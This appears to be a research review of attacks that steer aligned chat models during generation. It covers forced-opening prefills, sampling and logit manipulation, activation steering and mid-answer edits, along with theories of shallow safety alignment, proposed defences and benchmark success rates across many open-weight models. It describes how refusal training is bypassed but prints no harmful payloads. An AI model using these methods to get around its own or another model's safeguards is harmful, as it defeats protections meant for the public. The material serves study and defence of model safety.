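# Attacks that steer aligned language models during generation, and the defences against them

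## Text generation and the points where an attacker can intervene

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful material, and models trained this way are called "aligned". One family of attacks gets round this training while the model is writing its answer. The attacker supplies the answer's first words, changes how the software picks each next word, alters the model's internal activity, or interrupts the answer partway and redirects it. These attacks don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. They matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the user then controls every step of generation. Some commercial interfaces also give users part of this control.

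### How a chat model writes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores what could come next. Each token in its vocabulary gets a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In notation, the model supplies

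P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of the t-th answer token given the request x and all the answer tokens before it. Nothing in this expression records where the earlier tokens came from. A token that the model produced and a token that somebody typed in enter the calculation in the same way.

The drawing step has settings of its own. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses the term "decoding scheme" for the rule that maps logits to the distribution from which the software samples. The best-known setting is temperature, T, which divides every logit before softmax:

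pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible and one has a logit 4.6 higher than the other. At a temperature (T) of 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 99%. At T = 2 its probability falls to about 91%, and the other token's rises from about 1% to 9%. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With k = 1, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

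A single sampled token can matter a good deal because the model conditions all later tokens on it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step has a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰ chance, which is practically 1, of producing at least one over 500 tokens. Most implausible tokens do no harm, but if one comes at a point where the answer could go either way, the rest of the text tends to follow it.

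A language model processes a chat as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, describes how the library builds this sequence. The library joins the messages with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Then it adds the assistant header, the tokens that open the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Without the header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The library also lets a programmer leave the last assistant message unfinished so that the model continues it. This is called a prefill, and its ordinary uses, such as starting an answer in a required data format, are harmless.

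Reasoning models write working text in a reasoning channel before their final answer, and special tokens mark where that channel begins and ends. An attacker could therefore write the opening of either the reasoning or the final answer. According to Hugging Face, prefilling the final answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open for the model to continue.

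### Safety training and the first words

A base model, trained only to continue text from a large corpus, will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference-based training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to favour the kinds of answer that people rate more highly. Both methods aim to make the model refuse harmful requests.

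Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Because these refusals come at the start of the response, as a person's would, alignment training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues named this shallow alignment.

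Suppose, for illustration, that a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time when it gets a harmful request, and that these answers never turn harmful. Suppose also that after a compliant opening it continues harmfully 95% of the time. Without an attack, 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 of its answers are harmful, or 0.95%. If an attacker writes the compliant opening for the model, the first factor becomes 1 and 95% of answers are harmful. This raises the rate of harmful answers a hundredfold without changing the model's weights.

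A second invented model refuses at the outset 81% of the time and gives a harmful answer after 5% of its compliant openings. Without a forced opening, its rate of harmful answers is 0.19 × 0.05, or 0.95%, the same as the first model's. A tester who sends requests and reads the replies could not tell the two models apart. When an attacker forces a compliant opening, the first model gives harmful answers 95% of the time and the second 5%.

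The calculation assumes that a forced opening works as well as one the model would have chosen, which may not be true. The rare requests that a model complies with when no opening is forced may be the milder ones, and a clumsy opening may seem out of place. The compliance rate under a forced opening therefore has to be measured by experiment, because it can't be inferred from the ordinary refusal rate.

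### Four kinds of interference

An attacker can intervene at the opening of the answer by fixing its first tokens. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes the sequence as the request, the assistant header, k answer tokens fixed by the attacker, and then free generation. The forced text may be a short phrase of agreement, or it may run to several sentences or contain part of the answer itself, which makes it a deep prefill. Depth here means the number of answer tokens already in place when the model takes over.

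**The choice of tokens.** Here the model writes its own opening, but the attacker changes how tokens are drawn from its scores. The attacker can use unusual sampling settings or edit the logits directly to make the words that begin a refusal unlikely. In the two-token case above, a milder attack might lower the probability of the refusing opener from 99% to 91%. If nothing else changes, the chance of harm in the first invented model rises from 0.95% to about 8.6%.

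Between reading the tokens and producing logits, the model computes a long list of numbers at each position in each of its layers. These are its **hidden states**, and adding a chosen direction to them (activation steering) shifts what the model goes on to write. An attacker can use this to push the model away from safe behaviour. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews the technique as a defence, with directions that push a model towards safe behaviour. *J-Anchor* is a similar defence, in which Yang and colleagues restore the internal signal for refusal when a prefill has weakened it.

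An attacker can intervene **in the middle of the answer** by letting the model start, stopping it, changing or adding some text, and letting it continue. This gives the model the same kind of input as a deep prefill, but the attacker can react to what the model has already written, including a refusal. Forced openings and mid-answer edits both rely on autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction the answer has already taken.

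This family of attacks has been studied much less than attacks through the prompt. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks they found in 932 papers into 507 types. Six of these types fall under manipulation of decoding and generation, and they appear in 44 papers. Jailbreaking, their class for attacks that get past alignment mostly through the prompt, appears in 712. Their decoding and generation category differs slightly from the one used here because it includes attacks on the routers that decide which model handles a query. They also admit that several of the six types fit poorly in a survey of attacks made through a model's input, because they require access to the model's internals.

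Fine-tuning attacks and weight editing are related to this family but fall outside it. Fine-tuning attacks retrain the model. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six training steps on 100 harmful examples. Weight editing changes the model's stored numbers directly, without further training. A similar attack inside the family suppresses the refusal signal in the hidden states during a single run, and the model is unchanged once the run ends. Writing the same suppression permanently into the weights produces a different model, which misbehaves for everybody who uses that copy.

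Prompt attacks change neither the weights nor the generation process. The attacker writes only in the user's turn and relies on role-play, persuasion, disguised wording or a string of odd characters found by a search algorithm. The aim is often the same as a prefill's. Qi and colleagues point out that the search usually looks for a string that makes an affirmative opening likely, whereas a prefill inserts that opening directly. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) reports about a second of computing per request to produce a forced opening, and one to two hours for optimisation-based attacks.

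### What each level of access allows

Security researchers commonly sort attacks into white-box and black-box. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who can see some or all of the model's internals, such as its parameters and activations, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only inputs and outputs. This division fits generation-time attacks poorly, and it is more useful to classify them by what the attacker can write to. For example, an interface that accepts prefills reveals none of the model's internals but lets the user write the start of the model's response.

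| Access | Opening | Choice of tokens | Hidden states | Middle of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy of the weights | Yes | Yes, including direct edits to logits | Yes | Yes |
| Interface that accepts prefills or sampling settings | If it accepts prefills | Only through the settings on offer | No | If it accepts prefills, by sending back an edited answer |
| Ordinary chat window | No | No | No | No |

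Someone using a chat window can still ask the model to begin its response with certain words. This is a prompt attack because the model may not comply.

According to Vega and colleagues, to force the opening of a model's response, an attacker must be able to get a next-token prediction for any input. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this. An application that confines the user's text to the user's turn prevents it, whether the underlying model is open or closed, so closed models are not inherently safe. Some companies sell access with prefilling, though availability varies by company and model.

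A company that hosts its own model can also filter what goes into it and what comes out, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can switch such filters off, so the model has to depend mainly on what its training put into the weights.

### Attack success rate

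The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. Qi and colleagues call this share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack. The definition leaves many details unspecified, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 prefill strategies with five variants of each, or 115 attempts per request. They report the success rate of the best single strategy, where one success in five variants is enough, and the share of requests for which any of the 115 attempts worked. The first invented model, unforced, has a 0.95% chance of harm per answer. If every draw is independent and every request equally risky, the same model gives at least one harmful answer about 4.7% of the time in five tries and about 67%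 of the time in 115. Struppek and colleagues therefore give the unforced model 115 attempts as well, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the prefill.

The judge matters just as much. In tests by Vega and colleagues, an automatic classifier called Llama Guard found harm in 66% of one model's answers under attack, while an author reading the same answers found it in 91%. They suspect that the classifier put too much weight on apologetic phrases and too little on what followed. Results also depend on which text the judge sees. A forced opening can itself be harmful, and scoring it would count the attacker's words as the model's. Yang and colleagues therefore judge only the newly generated continuation, and Struppek and colleagues also hide the prefill from their judges.

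A harmful answer is not always useful to the attacker. Vega and colleagues found that some of their successful attacks produced only very general information, or information that may have been wrong. Struppek and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an answer only if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale of helpfulness to the attacker, but they did not check whether the content was correct.

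Common benchmarks do little to settle these differences. Iyer and colleagues audited six public benchmarks and found that none tests attacks through a model's internals, such as logit suppression. Researchers take lists of harmful requests from the benchmarks but use their own attacks, judges and rules for counting.

### Early work

The first studies date from 2023 and dealt with open models. Vega and colleagues gave Llama-2 and Vicuna, two early open chat models, the beginnings of compliant answers and called the method a priming attack. In the same year, Huang and colleagues obtained harmful answers from 11 models by changing only the decoding settings. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Yi, Liu and colleagues, classed that result under "logits-based attacks", together with methods that use a model's output probabilities to write better prompts.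 The survey therefore did not separate interference with generation from interference with the request. In their shallow-alignment account of June 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that forced openings, altered sampling and harmful fine-tuning all exploit one weakness, the concentration of safety training on an answer's first few tokens.

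## Why safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer

A safety-trained chat model begins as a base model, and developers of open-weight models often release both versions. Anyone can then give the two the same text and compare their next-token predictions to see where safety training changed them. When Qi and colleagues did this in 2024, they found most of the difference in the first few tokens of the answer. Later work offers conflicting explanations, which call for different defences. Developers need a new training method if late tokens are hard to train because they come late, but mostly need different training examples if the reason is that the model can already predict those tokens.

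### Measuring the change token by token

The comparison uses KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the next token,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P favours tokens to which Q gives little probability. Suppose there are only two possible opening tokens, one of which begins a refusal, and the aligned model chooses that token 96% of the time while the base model chooses it 5% of the time. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then about 2.7 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

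To compare aligned models with their base models, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI. At each position in an answer, they gave the aligned model and its base model the request and the answer up to that point, then computed the divergence between their predictions for the next token. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

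In a second experiment, the same team made base models look safe just by forcing their answers to open with a refusal. Without a forced opening, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4% when the answer had to start with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the three rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. This is probably because text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply, and base models learn that pattern from ordinary writing.

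Safety training can therefore work by raising the probability of a few opening words, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. The experiment on base models shows that this shortcut exists, and the KL profile is evidence that this is what happens in training.

Qi and colleagues also tested this idea by repeating their fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original model's, mainly for the first five tokens of the answer. The rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma's chat model, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The test used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how the model trained with the penalty would behave if an attacker wrote the start of its answer.

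### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues traced the pattern to the examples that models learn from. The people who write answers for supervised fine-tuning don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward can rarely penalise what would come next. Both methods therefore give the model very little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

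*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds another cause. To preserve usefulness, preference-based training usually includes a term based on KL divergence that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. This term favours small changes near the start of an answer.

Suppose a base model refuses a certain request 5% of the time. Of all the models that always refuse it, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model writes refusals exactly as the base model would and never gives any other answer. Its divergence is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. If the first few tokens determine whether an answer is a refusal, all of that divergence comes from those tokens. Changing the later tokens as well would increase the divergence without increasing the reward. When training estimates the KL penalty on the model's own samples, behaviour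 after a harmful opening barely affects the estimate, because the model rarely produces such an opening.

### Autoregressive consistency as the cause

These explanations don't account for why only the first few tokens of a refusal change much, when a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of them. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model has little left to learn from the later tokens, because the base model can already predict how an answer will continue once it has opened with a refusal.

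Their definition makes this precise. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which

p(next token of the text | everything before it) > 1 − ε.

They assume that this holds for the answers used in safety training, both refusals and harmful answers. Taken literally, every answer meets the definition, because every answer is finite and t_c can always be placed at the end. The argument is convincing only if t_c comes a few tokens into the answer.

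Training reduces a quantity called the loss. To do so, it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. Changing the weights changes the logits, which in turn changes the probabilities. The softmax Jacobian is the table of rates at which each probability changes as each logit changes. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. The size of the table is measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

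With only two possible tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, all four entries have size p(1 − p), so the norm is 2p(1 − p):

| Probability of the likelier token | Norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | about 0.02 |

A small change in the logits has about one twenty-fifth as much effect at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for a vocabulary of any size. The eigenvalues of the softmax Jacobian all lie between 0 and 1, so its squared norm can't exceed the sum of its diagonal entries, 1 − Σpᵢ². If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, that sum is below 2ε. If the logits' sensitivity to the weights also never exceeds some constant C, the gradient of a late prediction is smaller than C√(2ε), which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain.

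This result applies to any training objective. The paper then works through two of them. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ₊₁ | x, r₁, …, rₜ),

where x is the request and r is the refusal that the model should imitate. Each token contributes the gradient of its own probability divided by that probability. For a late token the numerator is small and the denominator is close to 1, so the contribution is small. The opening words of a refusal are different. The base model gives them a low probability, and dividing by a small number makes their contribution large.

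The second objective is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a form of preference-based training that needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same request, here a refusal r and a harmful answer h, and makes r more likely relative to h:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(r)/p₀(r)) − log(p(h)/p₀(h))]).

Here p₀ is the base model's probability, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token, as before.

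According to the theory of Lyu and colleagues, DPO mostly doesn't teach a model to abandon a harmful answer midway, even though it trains on harmful answers as the rejected half of each pair. After a few tokens, the base model is as certain how a harmful answer continues as how a refusal does, so the later tokens of both produce small gradients.

Their main theorem extends the argument from one training step to K steps. If late tokens have probabilities above 1 − εₖ before a step, they have probabilities above 1 − εₖ₊₁ after it, where

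εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C√(2εₖ) · η‖∇L‖ + (B/2) · η²‖∇L‖².

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, ‖∇L‖ is the size of the loss gradient, and B is an upper bound on how sharply the predictions can curve as the weights change. The guarantee weakens with every step, but slowly when εₖ is small. With a low enough learning rate, the late predictions end up within a chosen distance of the base model's.

If that is right, a model should continue a harmful answer wherever it turns harmful, not just at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting short harmful passages at random points in refusals, and models often continued the harmful passages.

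### How much the theorem proves

The theorem assumes near-certainty, and Lyu and colleagues measured how close two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, come to it. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the models gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, which they note is high for ordinary prose, where many different wordings would do equally well. They present this as support for a "soft" version of their assumption and don't claim that it verifies the assumption itself.

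However, the bound depends on the strict version. The norm of the softmax Jacobian never exceeds 0.5, whatever the vocabulary size, so the bound √(2ε) is informative only when it is below 0.5. This requires ε to be under 0.125, which means a next-token probability above 87.5%. At a probability of 0.5, the bound is 1 and adds no constraint.

The mechanism could still operate in a weaker form. If the next token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest is spread thinly over many others, the norm is about 0.25, half its maximum. An average of 0.5 may also come from a mixture of almost certain and uncertain tokens. But a gradient half the maximum size is still substantial, and there are many late tokens. One example refusal from Qi and colleagues is 325 tokens long. The limit on the late tokens' combined contribution grows with their number, so at the measured probabilities the theorem doesn't establish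 that the first few tokens dominate the total.

The theorem's condition on the learning rate is also restrictive, because it caps how far the weights can move in total during training. Suppose the late predictions must stay within 0.01 of the base model's. The Jacobian's norm is at most 0.5 at every position, so the same cap would keep any early probability from moving more than about 7 percentage points, unless the early logits respond more strongly to the weights than the late ones do. Safety training can change the opening far more than that. Lyu and colleagues assume the early change and prove only that the late predictions stay close to the base model's. The theorem therefore seems to describe the early part of training better than it describes a complete run.

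The argument also covers only gradient descent on the two objectives above, both of which use fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead trains on answers it samples itself, weighted by their reward. Part of the argument still applies, because a nearly certain prediction is hard to change under any objective, but the rest would need a separate proof. For now, the sampling argument of Qi and colleagues explains the reinforcement-learning case better, although it is informal.

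### The incomplete-learning account

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also blame weak gradients at late positions, but they explain the weakness differently. They argue that the training signal decays with position, so training ends before it has finished changing the later part of the answer. They apply this explanation to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO.

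Two proposed mechanisms may explain why safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer. First, a late token depends on a longer context, which is expected to dilute its gradient as it passes through the model's attention calculations. Second, early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights that handle them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term.

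Neither mechanism is obviously strong enough. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, the gradient from every position passes through the same number of layers, so only attention spreading over more tokens could dilute it. The second mechanism concerns gradients that reach early positions from later terms of the loss, but the formula that Bach and colleagues give for gradient concentration measures the gradient from the loss at a single position.

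The two theories differ on late tokens that the model doesn't expect. If predictability weakens the gradient, an unexpected token should produce a strong gradient wherever it appears. If position weakens it, a late token should produce a weak gradient even when it is unexpected.

Recovery examples come close to testing this, because they place a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer, where the preceding text makes a refusal unlikely. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, mixed with harmless requests. The fine-tuned model diverged much more from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers. Training can evidently change late predictions when the examples require it, which favours the predictability account. Position could still slow learning.

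Direct measurements of gradients haven't shown which theory is right. In the fine-tuning attack with 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues found much larger losses and gradients at the first few token positions than at later ones. Both theories predict this result, because the opening tokens come first and are also the ones that a refusing model expects least.

Bach and colleagues looked for evidence of unfinished training in "base-favored tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. With harmful requests and forced openings, they counted 45 of these tokens at the first positions and 35 from about the fifteenth position onwards. With harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words.

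These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to 1, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. These would include any harmful token that safety training had successfully suppressed. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

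One intervention lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, in proportion to the gap between the two models, while the Instruct model wrote its answers. The success rate of a four-token prefill attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. This shows that pushing the model away from the base model throughout an answer can protect it against a short forced opening, but not why the original training had left the later tokens close to the base model.

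### What a KL profile can establish

The same experiment gives typical figures for a KL profile, which plots divergence against position in the answer. Bach and colleagues report that the ordinary aligned model's divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on. With their intervention, the divergence fell from 10.0 to 6.0.

A divergence very close to zero on harmful text would be strong evidence of weakness, because the aligned model would be choosing its next token almost exactly as the base model does, at a point where the base model tends to continue the harm. But a divergence of 0.5 nats could be the difference between continuing and stopping. It is roughly what results when the base model is split evenly between two tokens and the aligned model gives one of them 95%.

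High divergence is harder to interpret, because any change raises it, including changes unrelated to safety. Suppose both models are partway through a harmful list. The base model writes the next item with a numeral 90% of the time and with a word 10% of the time, and the aligned model does the reverse. The divergence is about 1.76 nats, close to the peak in the ordinary aligned model's profile, even though the aligned model's answer is just as harmful as the base model's.

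In practice, much of the divergence comes from changes of style. *EOPSA* (2026) examines self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of another version of itself, and classifies the tokens on which the two versions diverge most. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence. The other 51.7% of the divergence came from function words and other tokens unrelated to safety.

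The effect of a word is also easy to confuse with the effect of its position. A word that appears mostly at the start of answers will show a high average divergence even if nothing about the word itself causes it. To separate the two effects, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the typical divergence at the positions where each token type appears and subtracts this baseline from the token's own average. The difference measures the divergence associated with the token rather than its position.

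Even a sound average may give little information about a particular answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies models trained to reason about safety before they respond, and uses their divergence from the base model to trace unsafe answers back to that model. The average divergence separated the answers somewhat, but was too noisy to divide them into clear groups.

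The profile also depends on the text used to compute it. Qi and colleagues scored both models on harmful answers written by a third model, which is the right choice for studying forced openings. A profile computed on refusals, or on a model's own answers, describes what happens when nobody has interfered.

### Models trained to change more of the answer

Some recent training methods spread the divergence over many more tokens. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A short round of fine-tuning taught the models to assess a request before answering it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe reasoning, safe answers, consistency between the two and useful advice. The trained models' divergence from their starting versions stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts but low on general tasks.

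Sun and colleagues present this as evidence of deep alignment. They also tested one of their models against three attacks: GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, and PAIR and TAP, in which a second model writes and refines the requests. The model resisted 97.33% of these attempts on average. All three attacks work through the prompt, so these tests don't show whether the sustained divergence would help against a forced opening. Some of the divergence may also come from the new habit of writing out a safety assessment, which changes many tokens at once.

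In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead made use of the concentration of safety behaviour in a few tokens. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. To isolate the effect of this training, they compared each trained model with a copy that had the same instructions but not the training. The divergence between the two was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked around the decision and faded after it.

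This profile isn't directly comparable with the 2024 one. Ma and colleagues started from chat models that had already received safety training, so their profile leaves out any effects of that earlier training. They also scored the models on replies that the original chat model had written without the new format. Those replies contained no assessment or decision, so the profile matches the assessment stage only in token position.

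They also went beyond the profile and edited the answers directly, replacing the model's assessment and decision with their own in 104 conversations that ended in a harmful request. A forced decision to refuse made even the untrained copies safe every time, much as a refusal opening had done for the base models in 2024. A forced decision to comply made the untrained copies far less safe. The trained models held up much better, so training had affected the reply as well as the decision.

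Ma and colleagues then forced the models to decide to refuse, and followed that decision with the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained copies' safety. The trained Llama model resisted short insertions well and weakened gradually as they grew longer. Training protected Qwen3-8B only marginally, and with longer insertions it did about as badly as its untrained copy. Ma and colleagues designed their defence for attackers who control only the user's turns, and they treat attackers who can write into the model's answer as outside its scope.

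## Experiments that force the opening of an answer

Ma and colleagues do not consider attackers who can write into the model's answer. Other researchers have studied those attackers by measuring how often a model continues harmfully after a prefill. The two main studies are from 2026. Struppek and colleagues tried many kinds of prefill on many open-weight models. Brůna, Bridges and Ek, in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested what happens when the attacker also writes the model's reasoning.

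### The probability that a prefill changes

Let x be a harmful request, o an opening of k tokens, and H the event that the rest of the answer is harmful. When nobody interferes,

P(H | x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · P(H | x, o),

where the sum runs over every possible opening of that length. A prefill fixes the opening as ô, and the probability of harm becomes

P(H | x, ô).

Safety training mainly changes P(o | x), the probability of each opening. Forcing the opening removes this factor, leaving only the model's behaviour after that opening, which ordinary requests seldom reveal.

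The attacker also chooses the opening ô, and an attack that fails with one opening may succeed with another. An experiment with a single prefill therefore gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The text has to be in the answer itself to have this effect. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed the same short, readable text either at the end of the user's request or at the start of the answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 2% of harmful requests when the text ended the request and 69% when it started the answer. The model also gave the text far more attention weight when it started the answer, in every layer but the first, but this correlation doesn't show that attention causes the difference in compliance.

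### Fifty models and 23 kinds of prefill

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six developers, including base models without safety training. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they used 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each, 115 in total, most of them written by a separate model with its refusals removed. Two automatic judges scored each continuation, and the lower score counted, so an attempt succeeded only if both judges rated the same answer as harmful enough.

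Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of prefill kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the two success rates are

best kind = maxₐ (1/N) Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

any kind = (1/N) Σᵣ maxₐ maxᵥ S(r, a, v).

Suppose there are two requests and two kinds of prefill, and each kind works on a different request. The best-kind rate, for an attacker who uses the same kind on every request, is 50%, while the any-kind rate, for an attacker who tries every kind on each request, is 100%.

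In the matched baseline, the unforced model also gets 115 attempts per request. For the any-kind comparison, a request counts as a success if at least one of those answers is harmful. For the best-kind comparison, Struppek and colleagues split the unforced answers into 23 groups of five and report the most successful group. These groups differ only by chance, so the baseline includes the same advantage from picking the best of 23.

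The results for six large models that were recent at the time are as follows. All figures are percentages of the 179 requests.

| Model | Unforced, best group | Best kind of prefill | Unforced, any attempt | Any kind of prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |
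| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |

For five of the six, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% to 96% of requests, and the full list succeeded on nearly all of them. (The paper's text gives Qwen3-Next Instruct a rate above 90% for the best kind, but its results table gives 87.2%.) How much the prefills added depends on how often the model failed without them. Kimi-K2-Thinking went from 8.9% without prefills to 100% with them, so they account for almost all of its failures. DeepSeek-R1 already gave a harmful answer to 83.2% of requests without prefills when asked often enough, so they mainly saved the attacker time.

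The pattern held on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that also covers fraud, hate and disinformation. On this set, the same six models had any-kind rates from 79.6% to 96.5%.

Qwen3-Next Thinking looks much more resistant than the other models, partly because an attack counts as successful only if both judges agree on the same answer. The best kind of prefill succeeded on 87.7% of requests according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, so the model looks much less resistant under either judge alone. The judges evidently disagreed about many of its answers.

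Comparing base and chat models in the study helps test whether alignment is shallow. Without a prefill, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave at least one harmful answer to 95.0% of requests and the chat version to 67.0%. With prefills, the rates were 98.3% and 97.2%, and the best-kind rates were 89.9% and 91.1%. Prefills thus removed the clear difference that safety training had made, which is what one would expect if training had changed P(o | x) and little else. Rates this close to 100% can hide a remaining difference, but the best-kind rates are lower and still show none.

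### Model size

Larger models were not generally better at resisting forced openings. Among the Llama 3 chat models, which run from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the any-kind rate stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%. Size did help when the opening was not forced. The unforced rate was around 90% for the models of up to 8 billion parameters, about 80% at 70 billion and 67.0% at 405 billion. The largest model would therefore look safest in tests that used only ordinary requests, even though prefill attacks worked on it about as often as on the smaller models.

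The any-kind rate shows little about the effect of model size, because most models score near its maximum. The best-kind rate is more informative, but it shows no consistent effect of size either. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of Qwen3 models, the best-kind rate fell from 81.6% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 55.3% at 14 billion, then returned to 81.6% at 32 billion. When they skipped the reasoning and prefilled the answer, the rate mostly rose with size, from 77.1% to 91.1%. In the later Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the any-kind rate rose with size, from 69.8% to 77.7% to 84.4%. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and alignment methods matter more than parameter count, which fits these figures, though they did not vary training and size separately.

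### Which kinds of prefill worked

Averaged over the six large models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful kinds of opening averaged between 67% and 74%. Garbled text, such as reversed words or words broken up by punctuation, did poorly.

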